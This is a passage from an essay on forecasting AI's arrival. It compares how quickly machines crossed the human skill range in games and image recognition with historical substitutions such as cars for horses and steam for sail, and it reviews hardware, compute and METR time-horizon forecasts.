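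The StarCraft dates are the weakest. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, bases the start date on private conversations with people who write programs for this strategy game. The end date is that of a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. The early programs played the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won by controlling the game faster and more accurately than any human could, and Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks they were mostly right. DeepMind later limited AlphaStar to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move the camera as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, that version outperformed 99.8% of players, which is very good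 but not clearly superhuman.

Image recognition looks like the exception. In the ImageNet test, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the weak end of human performance at 81%, the median score of five people, including AI Impacts researchers. A program passed that in 2012. The paper sets the strong end at one trained person's error rate of 5.1%, which a program beat in 2015. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong.

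Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a more careful comparison with five trained people. Only models from 2020 matched the best of them, which would lengthen the crossing from three years to eight. People were still more accurate than the best model at recognising inanimate objects. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns more generally that claims of human-level performance depend on which people took the test, often a small group who happened to be available.

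AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* concludes that machines take "on the order of decades" to cross the range of human performance, but acknowledges that most of its examples are board games. None of the five crossings involves a language model. Margondai and colleagues give a much shorter time of one to two years for recent systems, but they measure from "well below expert", which may be far above a beginner's level.

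Machines can also pass through part of the human range much faster than the rest. Go programs spent over thirty years in that range, which gave club players years of warning that they would be overtaken. Yet as late as September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional in an even game. Six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, so professionals had almost no warning.

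The measurement could start even later, when a company begins to train a particular system. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess within hours. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* excludes such cases because other programs had reached the level of weak players decades earlier. That is right for a history of the field, but training time also matters for a forecast, because a company with a working method may be able to get from weak to strong human performance quickly on a new task.

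### Why the range is so wide

Yudkowsky had argued that AI should pass quickly from weak to strong human performance, because he thinks the difference between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. In his view, AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might go from average person to Einstein in a day. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander says he found this convincing until he saw Grace's data, and he considers several ways to reconcile the data with the argument.

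Grace attributes some of the differences between people to harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design. Alexander thinks this explanation leaves too much unexplained, because the gap between a mouse and a person should still be much larger than the gaps between people.

He also suggests that brains may be badly suited to chess, so weak players may be near the bottom of what is possible. He compares this to a girl whose powerful computer runs only Minecraft, so she builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, which is slow no matter how fast the computer is. But driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, and when he wrote, self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

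Jaggedness, or unevenness across abilities, might explain why self-driving cars have been slow to cross the human range, since they have excellent reflexes but cope badly with ice. Alexander still found it surprising that superhuman and subhuman abilities so often average out to within the human range. One of his readers offered a good answer: people hold contests only where both sides have a chance. They don't race computers at filling in spreadsheets, for example, so a list of famous contests will include too many tasks where machines crossed the human range slowly.

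Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is enormous. Suppose a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reaches the chimpanzee's level in five years and keeps the same pace needs another 20 years to reach the average person's level and 25 more to reach Einstein's. Alexander also drew a less comforting conclusion, that intelligence may be easy to increase once the right design exists, because evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to people in a short time.

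Another reader attributed the slow progress in chess to how the programs searched for moves. Older programs examined every sequence of moves to a certain depth, and the number of sequences multiplies with each extra move. If it grows sixfold per move, chips that double in speed every two years add one move of depth about every five years, so exponentially faster computers bring only steady gains in play. AlphaGo spent less time on hopeless moves, which may be why it improved so abruptly. If this is right, the 49 years in chess reflect how people programmed computers as much as how widely human skill varies.

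### The Elo arithmetic

Jones's chess example covers a narrower span. In the ten years from 2000, with programs gaining 50 points a year, his grandmaster goes from winning 90% of games to losing 90%. The Elo formula for a player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's lead in rating points. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points. Going from 382 behind to 382 ahead takes about 763 points, which is 15 years at 50 points a year. To do it in ten, programs would have had to gain about 76 a year.

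Chess programs didn't improve that fast. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tracks the best program on the Swedish list each year, starting with a rating of 1631 in 1984. The top rating rose by an average of 58 points a year to Rybka's 2902 in 2006, then by 47 a year to the leading program's 3558 in 2020. Some of these gains came from faster computers. Jones's figure of 50 points a year is therefore a fair average, but his figure of ten years is too short.

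His starting date also looks late. On a straight line from 1984 to 2006, a grandmaster rated 2500, the minimum for the title, would have expected to score 90% against the best programs in about 1992 and 10% in about 2006. By 2000 the programs would have been slightly stronger than that grandmaster. Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, tied 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. According to Chess Daily News, he lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006, and Rybka 3 later beat a grandmaster who had the first move and an extra pawn in every game.

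Draws complicate the comparison, because Elo counts a draw as half a win. A player who wins 90% of games and draws the rest scores 95%, which takes a lead of 512 points. At 50 points a year, the reversal from 512 points behind to 512 ahead takes about 20 years. But Jones may have meant 90% of the games that weren't drawn. If 23% of games are draws, winning 90% of the others gives a score of about 81%, which takes a lead of 250 points, and the reversal takes ten years.

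That many draws is plausible. The Spectator Australia notes that fewer than a quarter of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner. But Carlsen and his opponents were nearly equal in strength, and draws become rarer as the gap grows.

Even fifteen years is much shorter than 49, because under the formula the expected score changes fastest when the two sides are nearly level. A program 800 points behind has an expected score of 1%. This rises to 9% at 400 points behind, 50% when level, and 91% at 400 points ahead. At 50 points a year, each of these steps takes eight years, but the first adds only 8 percentage points to the expected score, while the other two add 41 each.

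### Seconds per word

The translation company Translated tracks the last part of this transition, when machines approach the level of the best professionals. It measures *time to edit*, the time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine's translation, per word of the original. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on over two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The company defines the singularity as the point where a machine's translation takes no longer to check than a colleague's translation that needs no changes, which takes about one second per word.

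Editing machine translations took about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds by January 2023, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). At that rate of decline, roughly 0.2 seconds a year, it would take one second per word in about 2028. Marco Trombetti, the translation firm's chief executive, limited his forecast to the ten leading languages and texts of average complexity. He said some rare languages and subjects might never reach that point.

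This is a crossover at one task, and the measure is a rather good one because it records how long people spend fixing a machine's mistakes. The forecast is less convincing. A straight line that reaches one second in 2028 would reach zero five years later, which is impossible because checking a sentence includes the time taken to read it. The decline has to slow at some point, and that could happen before it reaches one second.

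The company also left out every sentence that the translator didn't change. Suppose a sentence that needs changes takes 3 seconds per word and one that doesn't takes 1. If the share of sentences needing no changes rises from 20% to 60%, the true average falls from 2.6 to 1.8 seconds, but the published figure stays at 3. The measure could therefore miss much of the progress that matters most to customers. Error counts are a useful check. In 2022 Translated reported about 50 errors per thousand words in machine translations, against about 10 after a top translator reviewed them.

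Translated, which sells translations, had a commercial interest in the result. The later data come largely from its own translation engine, ModernMT, inside its own editing tool. The company predicted that demand would grow at least a hundredfold for machine translation and at least tenfold for professional translation.

The predicted date of 2028 has not come yet, and it seems to be moving later. In March 2026, OKdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) repeated the claim with the same starting figure from 2015. Four years from that article would be 2030, though the headline may just repeat an old estimate. New figures from Translated would show whether the trend stayed linear after large language models arrived.

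### When people stopped helping

Machines passed the best chess players in about 2006, but for some years a person and a machine together could beat either alone. In *freestyle* chess, players may consult computers and one another. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)* describes how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a 2005 freestyle tournament because they knew when to overrule their machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone.

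The writer Gwern Branwen thought that the period in which a human partner could improve a program's play lasted "barely a decade" in chess and at most a year in Go. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes his argument that the chess period would have been shorter if organisers had kept holding tournaments for human-machine teams, or if more people had worked on chess programs after Deep Blue. In Go, a champion might have caught the kind of blunder that cost AlphaGo a game against Lee Sedol, but Branwen thought that by the Ke Jie match a year later, a human partner would only have made the program worse.

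Correspondence chess suggests a later date. Players may use engines and can spend days on a move, so they have time to find what the engines miss. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, held from 2020 to 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he describes a move from 2017 that engines had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. He says people could still outdo their engines in this way until about 2021, when neural-network engines became too strong.

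One of Edwards's games from the final shows how little was left for a human to contribute. He spent 37 moves trying to lure an opponent's pawn forward, and it was still two squares short of where he wanted it. He thought he could force its next move too, but not within the fifty moves that the rules allow without a capture or a pawn move, and the game was drawn. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) still claims that humans contribute by choosing positions that allow slow manoeuvring, even though the engine rates them as equal.

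The results suggest that this contribution is small. According to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. The remaining 16 players played 120 games against each other, with only four wins. Edwards had two wins and says one came from a clerical error. During the next final, a contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) wrote that the only win might come from somebody miscopying the engine's move.

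So many draws mean that a person who still adds something can rarely turn it into a win. By Edwards's account, this became true about fifteen years after programs had overtaken the best humans. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because two perfect players would presumably draw as well.

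## What past technology substitutions show

*Technology substitution* is the replacement of one technology by another in the same use, measured by the new technology's share of that use. It usually takes much longer than the date of the first superior machine would suggest. The records of farming and shipping show how quickly people switch to a machine when they are free to, because nobody kept tractors off farms or steamships out of ports the way chess organisers keep engines out of human tournaments.

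### The arithmetic of replacement

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, described many such replacements with one curve. They assumed that a technology which has won a few per cent of a use will go on to win all of it. They also assumed that its share f grows in proportion to both the share it has and the share it has still to win:

df/dt = 2α·f·(1 − f).

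The solution is

f/(1 − f) = exp(2α(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the date of equal shares and α sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the share itself follows an S-shaped curve.

*Takeover time* is how long a new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of a use. Over that time, the ratio of its share to the old technology's share rises from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so takeover takes about 4.4/(2α), or 2.2/α, years.

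*The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) applied the model to American roads, using non-farm horses and mules as a rough count of horse-drawn vehicles. In 1905 there were just under 80,000 motor vehicles and about 3.3 million of these animals, a ratio of 0.024. In 1930 there were 23 million cars and 0.3 million animals, a ratio of 77. The logarithm of the ratio rose from −3.72 to 4.34 in 25 years, or by 0.32 a year, which makes α 0.16 and takeover time about 14 years. The line through the two points reaches zero, where the shares are equal, in mid-1916. Nakicenovic gives the date as 1917.

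The year 1910 provides a separate check on the line. The US Department of Agriculture bulletin *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925) gives 3.18 million horses off farms that year. Americans then had almost half a million motor vehicles, about 13% of the combined total, compared with 11% on the line.

A forecaster in 1905 would have done slightly worse. In 1900 there were 8,000 motor vehicles and 2.9 million non-farm horses. A line through the 1900 and 1905 figures reaches equal shares in 1913 or 1914, about three years too early.

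Other figures from Nakicenovic give very different takeover times.

| Substitution in the United States | Shares used | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Four-wheel brakes on new cars | Just over 1% in 1923, 90% in 1927 | Under 3 years |
| Closed bodies on new cars | 1% in 1915, 50% in 1925 | About 10 years |
| Cars for horses and mules on roads | 2% in 1905, 99% in 1930 | About 14 years |
| Steam for sail, by tonnage | 1% in 1819, 50% in the 1880s | Roughly 60 years |
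| Surfaced for unsurfaced roads | 10% in 1910, 90% in the 1980s | About 75 years |

A manufacturer could fit better brakes to next year's car without anyone else having to build or learn anything new. Ships last for decades, and a road network takes even longer to build. But in 1905 only 8% of American roads had a hard surface, and cars finished replacing horses before half of them did.

The model is weak as a forecasting tool because it assumes that the newcomer wins. It fits best in cases where people already know the newcomer won. Steam and electric cars also had a share of the early car market, but most of them had gone by the 1930s. Anyone who applies the formula to AI's share of new computer code is assuming that AI will win.

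The other weakness is that a curve that fits the past may not hold in the future. Nakicenovic extended the model to several competing sources of energy, matched more than a century of American data, and projected that natural gas would be the country's largest source after the 1980s. Oil was still well ahead of gas at the end of the twentieth century.

### Horses in town and on the farm

Jones says that 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Census counts in USDA's *Horses and Mules* show a slower decline on farms, where most of the animals were.

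| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Fall since the previous count | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 million | – | – |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 25% | 620,000 |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 26% | 500,000 |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 45% | 630,000 |
| 1959 | 3.0 million | 61% | 490,000 |

The farm total fell 60% between 1930 and 1950, not 90%. Adding non-farm animals hardly changes this, since only about 0.3 million were left in 1930. By 1959 the farm total was still only 88% below its 1920 level, so a 90% fall took about four decades.

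The decline was gradual but uneven. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, pointed out that the percentage losses were getting larger. They grew largely because the total was shrinking, while the average loss between censuses stayed at roughly 500,000 to 630,000 animals a year. Csorba's figures for single years vary more, rising from 314,000 for 1940 to a peak of 979,000 for 1947, then falling to 226,000 for 1958.

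Jones's figure does fit the horses in towns, twenty years earlier. The number of horses off farms fell by about 90%, from 3.18 million in 1910 to 0.3 million in 1930, with mules included in the later count. These counts are less reliable than the farm census, but the fall is too large for that to matter much.

At first, the national total showed little sign that cars were replacing horses. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of horses off farms fell by about 1.5 million, but farms gained about 1.2 million horses and mules. Tractors then began to replace these animals on farms too.

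A drop in breeding was an earlier warning sign. In January 1920, American farms had 1.33 million colts between one and two years old but only 1.20 million under one. Some colts die in their first year, so the younger group would have been larger if breeding had been steady. A single year's drop could have been an accident, but horse prices were also falling, and USDA had "no doubt" that motor vehicles were responsible.

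New purchases are a similar early sign. Cars made up half of new road vehicles in 1914, three years before they made up half of those in use. By 1924 American manufacturers were making almost no horse-drawn vehicles for the road, though some old ones remained in use until about 1930. Hiring is likewise an earlier sign of whether employers are replacing workers, because the number of people employed changes more slowly.

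Tractors took over more slowly than cars. American farms had 246,000 tractors in 1920 and about 4.69 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). The 1954 census was the first to count more tractors than horses and mules, according to Harold William Thorpe. Putting these figures into Fisher and Pry's formula gives a takeover time of about 31 years, with tractors equaling horses and mules in number in 1953.

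However, counting one tractor as equal to one horse is misleading. If a tractor did the work of five animals, every ratio of new to old would be five times as large, and equal shares would come in about 1942. The takeover time would still be 31 years, because multiplying every ratio by the same number doesn't change how fast the ratios grow. The choice of unit can therefore shift the crossover date by a decade without affecting the speed of the change.

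Csorba's account of farm work suggests why tractors took so long to replace horses and mules. Farmers first switched to tractors for larger machines that needed several animals, and by the 1950s horses and mules mostly pulled light equipment on small farms. A 1943 study in the South found that, for certain jobs, tractors cut operating expenses per acre by up to 50% compared with mules. But a farmer with a small plot of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its equipment unless he could also do paid work with them for his neighbours.

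Suppose a tractor costs $400 a year to own and saves $4 an acre. It pays on farms of more than 100 acres. If the cost of ownership falls by 5% a year, the threshold drops to about 60 acres after ten years. A tractor would start to pay on a 90-acre farm in a particular year, but the switch to tractors across the country would continue for decades.

Many farmers kept horses and mules they didn't need much. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. Fifteen percent of the country's farm horses and mules did no farm work at all, except perhaps to carry a rider.

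### Steam, sail and coal

Shipowners faced a similar threshold, measured in miles. Wind was free, while a steamship had to buy coal and give up cargo space to carry it. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* estimates that a steamship built in 1855 needed about 40% of its cargo space for coal when crossing the Atlantic.

If that crossing is 3,000 miles, the coal for a voyage twice as long without refuelling would take 80% of the space and leave 20% for cargo. If engineers then halve the coal an engine burns, the space for cargo rises by a third on the shorter voyage, from 60% to 80%, and triples on the longer one, from 20% to 60%. Better engines therefore helped most on the routes where steam had been impractical.

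Engineers did make improvements of that size. The *Bothnia* of 1874 burnt less than half as much coal per horsepower as the earlier *Britannia*, according to Sea History (1992).

In 1971 the economic historian C. Knick Harley explained the shift from sail to steam by comparing costs at different distances. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) gives some of his figures for the early 1870s. Carrying a million ton-miles of cargo by steam cost £100 on a voyage of 1,000 miles, £111 on 5,000 miles and £114 on 10,000 miles.

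By then distance added little to the cost of steam, so small savings could make it cheaper than sail on much longer routes. If shipping by sail cost £112 at every distance, steam would be cheaper on voyages of up to about 6,700 miles. A 1% fall in the cost of steam would raise that limit to about 8,500 miles. Real sailing costs also varied with the route, but the example shows why there was no single date when steam became cheaper than sail.

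Emigrants switched from sail to steam nearly two decades later on the Australian route than on the Atlantic (Hatton, 2025, *Migration to Australia, the Transition from Sail to Steam*).

| Voyage | When steam could compete or took over | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean fruit trade, about 3,000 miles | By 1865 | Kaukiainen |
| Across the Atlantic | 1860s | The Geography of Transport Systems |
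| Britain to South Asia | 1870s | The Geography of Transport Systems |
| Emigrants to Australia | Early 1880s | Hatton |
| Britain to Singapore and Hong Kong | By the 1890s | The Geography of Transport Systems |

The type of cargo mattered too. Steamers entered the China tea trade soon after the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and quickly drove sailing ships out of it, according to Gresham College's *An Engine of Commerce*. That was well before the 1890s date in the table for Hong Kong. Tea merchants paid extra for the first leaves of the season, a premium that bulk cargo didn't earn, so a fast ship carrying tea could cover the cost of its coal.

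A fleet can change slowly even when each route switches quickly. According to Kaukiainen, steam took about 25 years after 1865 to become competitive on long-distance bulk routes. If the longest of these were about 10,000 miles, the distance over which steam could compete grew by nearly 300 miles a year. If it grew by exactly 300 miles a year, trade were spread evenly over voyages of up to 12,000 miles, and each route took a single year to switch, steam would still need 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of the trade.

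The best way to reconcile Jones's argument with the horse counts is to distinguish individual farms, routes and offices from the economy as a whole. A steady improvement can make a machine the better choice quite suddenly for one of them, but they don't all reach that point at once. Jones's own experience at Anthropic, where Claude took over most of his question-answering in six months, is like the change on a single route.

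Steamships also created work for sailing ships, which were the cheapest way to send them coal at ports around the world. *The Collier Problem* quotes one account that the shipping company P&O needed 170 sailing ships to supply 50 steamers. In Cotra's terms, steam had not reached adequacy on these routes, because steamships would have stopped running without sailing ships to supply their coal.

### Better, cheaper and more common

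Both histories contain three dates that people often treat as one: when a machine does a job better (faster or more reliably), when it does the job more cheaply, and when it has half the market. These may come in that order.

Steamships were faster and more punctual than sailing ships long before they were cheaper. *From Sail to Steam* (2025) finds that steam cut travel times on voyages to Barcelona by 61–70%, so a ten-day trip took three or four days, and that the gain was larger in winter. By 1835, steamers were running regularly between Bombay and Suez, about 3,000 miles apart. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that passengers could see from the start that steamers kept better time, yet sailing fleets kept growing alongside them for thirty years.

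The steamship *Great Britain* made 32 voyages on the Australian route between 1852 and 1875 and carried nearly 16,000 passengers. Most other steamship ventures on the route failed.

It is harder to date when cars became cheaper than horses. In the 1930s a horse-drawn vehicle covered 10 to 20 miles a day on average, and a motor vehicle covered at least 35. A car that went 35 miles a day could cost more than twice as much per day as a horse that went 15 and still be cheaper per mile. A doctor with distant patients may therefore have saved money with a car years before a family that rarely left town.

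| Substitution | Better performance | Lower cost in use | Half the market | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships on voyages of about 3,000 miles | By 1835 | By 1865 | 1880s | About 30 years, then about 20 |
| Steamships with emigrants to Australia | 1852 | Uncertain | Early 1880s | About 30 years in all |
| Tractors on American farms | By 1920, for heavy work | By 1943, for some Southern work | About 1942, or 1953 by simple count | Up to 23 years, then between none and 10 |
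| Cars on American roads | About 1900 | Uncertain | 1917 | About 17 years in all |

These gaps are rough. The market date in the top row covers the whole American fleet, including ships on longer routes, so steam probably accounted for half of the shorter voyages earlier. The dates when tractors and cars began to perform better are inferred from people having begun to buy them in significant numbers.

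Even so, the table casts doubt on any forecast that dates replacement to the arrival of the first superior machine. It also suggests that the delay depends on whether quality or low cost comes last. Early steamships were better than sailing ships but expensive, so sailing ships survived until steamships burned less coal. Language models are often cheap before they are good enough, as in Jones's office, where quality was the last obstacle. Customers who already have such a system can switch to it as soon as it improves.

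### Whether sail improved because of steam

All these dates also depend on how fast the old technology improves. Writers on innovation often describe a *sailing ship effect*, in which an established technology improves faster because a new one threatens it. If the effect is strong, a forecast based only on the new technology's progress will be too early.

Sailing ships improved, but whether competition from steam was the cause is disputed. Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, reviewed the maritime evidence and found no such effect among sailing ships. Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar show that sailing became much safer before steam was a serious rival. In the 1780s, about 5% of British ships that left for the United States in summer never returned. Losses on ocean routes had halved by the 1820s. Others still defend the effect, mainly with examples from other industries.

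The evidence on safety can't settle the dispute alone, because sailing ships could have improved before steam and then improved faster after it. But it does show that their improvement in the nineteenth century isn't enough to prove steam was the cause.

A response matters less the faster the newcomer improves. Suppose a machine starts at twice the cost of the old method. If its cost falls by 2% a year and the old method doesn't improve, it catches up in about 34 years. If the old method also gets cheaper, by 1% a year, catching up takes about 68 years. But if the machine's cost falls by 20% a year, the same 1% response delays it by less than two months. People who work harder or learn better methods can therefore delay a slowly improving machine by decades, but not one that improves as quickly as recent AI.

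### Horses and people

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief expected human workers to become less important in production, much as horses had in farming after tractors arrived. Pesce, in *Peri-Singular*, now makes a similar comparison for programmers, copywriters and lawyers. He adds that AI competes with the thinking that people have relied on since engines began competing with muscles.

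Many economists reply that workers, unlike horses, can retrain, own machines and vote. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have also argued that people have an advantage in new and more complex tasks, while horses had none.

Retraining has worked well in the past, but only because workers had other jobs to move into. Farm workers found jobs in factories and offices. Horses could still work on farms as they were replaced elsewhere, but only for about a decade. From 1910 to 1920, their numbers hardly changed on farms but fell by nearly half elsewhere. Retraining also doesn't always make people competitive again. In Pesce's example, professional Go players abandoned much of what they knew after AlphaGo's victories and learned new moves from the machines, but still couldn't compete with them.

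Unlike horses, which got their feed however much the farm earned, workers can own shares in machines and get part of what the machines produce. This protects workers who own enough, but replacing a $50,000 salary with investments that return 4% a year takes $1.25 million, far more than most workers own.

Voters could make up the difference through taxes and public payments. Horses had no such influence over what became of them. Their owners decided, and nearly half of the horses and mules that left American farms in 1956 were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Voters can also slow a substitution by requiring a human doctor or driver, but voting can mainly affect people's income. People who lived comfortably on what machines produced would have avoided the fate of horses, but machines would still have replaced them at work.

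Economists also point out that a worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still have something useful to do, because machine time spent on one job isn't available for another. This implies that the worker can earn some wage, but it may be too low to live on. Horses could still pull ploughs in 1950, but if a horse did $60 of work a year and ate $80 of feed, its owner had no reason to replace it when it died.

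The strongest part of the reply to Leontief is that new work keeps appearing. Whether it will support a large human workforce depends on how quickly AI learns to do it too. Suppose that each year 2% of all work is a new kind that only people can do at first. If AI needs 20 years to master each new kind, only people will be able to do about 40% of all work. If AI needs two years, the share will be about 4%.

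Steam gave sailing ships plenty of new work carrying coal, but that work depended on steamers being too inefficient to carry their own fuel. As engines improved, steamers needed less coal and could deliver more of it themselves.

Farm horses stayed in use several decades longer than horses in towns because a car couldn't plough a field. Engineers had to design a different machine for farm work, and then smaller and more versatile versions for smaller farms. People may not get a similar delay, because a language model that answers technical questions can also draft contracts and write software without anyone building a new machine for each job. If the next models can learn unfamiliar work just as easily, people who move to a new occupation may find that AI can already do it.

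## How a date is worked out, and how far it can be trusted

A forecast of when the singularity might happen needs a threshold and an estimate of how fast AI is approaching it. Forecasters get these in four main ways: by comparing computers with the brain, extending a trend in what AI can do, fitting a curve to AI's share of some kind of work, or asking people who follow the subject.

### Matching computers to the brain

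Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, made the best-known forecast from hardware, and he started from the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave Moravec 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

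Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which played about as well as Kasparov, had special chips that did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction. If it were one 3,000th, the brain would be 90 times as powerful as Moravec estimated. With computers doubling in power every year, that would delay the forecast by six and a half years.

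The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target. He doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to do what a person could do, and thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his figures had changed.

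| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | When he expected the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a project on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Between the last two rows, he raised the target tenfold and cut the price to a tenth. The date hardly moved, because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster.

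The hardware arrived roughly on time or early. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) noted that graphics chips had put the computing power Moravec thought matched a human brain within a hobbyist's reach, about a decade sooner than he had expected. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, estimated that running that much hardware cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started.

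Nobody had a program that could do a person's work on any computer, so Moravec's forecast is much better as a forecast of computer prices than of AI. His $1,000 condition was also too strict, because a $1,000 computer that works 40 hours a week for about three years costs 16 cents an hour, while a person costs at least a hundred times as much. Grace thought someone would build the machine once it cost $1 million, which brings the date forward by a little over a decade.

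Other estimates of the brain's computing power lead to very different dates, as in Kendiukhov's model. Grace took three estimates from an earlier study of what it would take to simulate a brain in detail. If computing became ten times cheaper every four years, the hardware would compete with a $100-an-hour worker in 2027 on the lowest estimate and in 2055 on the highest. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30% chance that hardware as powerful as a brain, and as cheap to run, already existed. It gave a 45% chance that such hardware would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

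### Cotra's forecast from training

Moravec expected companies to do the training on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into every robot. Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, forecast when companies could afford that training. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* explains how the forecast worked and why its date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late.

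Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra made five guesses at how many operations it would take to train AGI. One used the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ operations, and others started from the human brain. She combined the guesses into a weighted average, then estimated how quickly effective compute (chips and algorithms together) would grow to that level.

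She and Tom Davidson, who later updated the model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year covers that distance in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about 12, so a forecaster starting from 2020 would get 2042 or 2032. (Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a later date.)

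Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Correcting this alone would cut the 22 years to 13. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. She had also warned that she had spent the least time on this input.

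Davidson's 2023 version added the possibility of recursive self-improvement, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put newer growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030. Correcting the growth figures changed the date more than adding self-improvement had. The new date is close to what many forecasters now expect, but they rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

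Cotra's model assigned a probability of less than 10% to dates as early as those now typically forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised it for treating uncertain growth rates as single numbers. If a forecaster thinks 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth are equally likely, the forecast should be an even chance of 2042 or 2032, rather than a date halfway between them. By 2022, Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040.

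### Extending a trend to a threshold

Forecasters can avoid guessing about brains by measuring what AI does and extending the trend. METR's time horizon is the usual choice. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every d months, it reaches a task of L hours after

d × log₂(L/16) months.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
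|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| One year | 7.0 | 28 months (summer 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |

The faster rate is slightly below the one Redwood Research saw in 2025, when the doubling time was about 3.5 months. The slower rate allows for a return to a more gradual trend.

The starting value is uncertain because METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours, is at the edge of what METR's tasks can measure. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date comes four or seven months earlier, depending on the doubling time used, and if it was 8 hours, every date comes that much later. For the year-long task, this uncertainty matters less than the choice of doubling time, which shifts the date by 21 months.

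The kind of task can matter more than either. A Redwood Research post from March 2026 estimates that the horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 16 hours, it would be 320 hours on these, so AI had already passed a month of work. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the post estimates a horizon a half or a third as long as METR's, which would delay the dates by 4 to 11 months.

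The table also uses a 50% success rate, and dates for stricter rates could be years later. The post's author expected the 50% horizon on the easily checked software tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon would still be hours or days.

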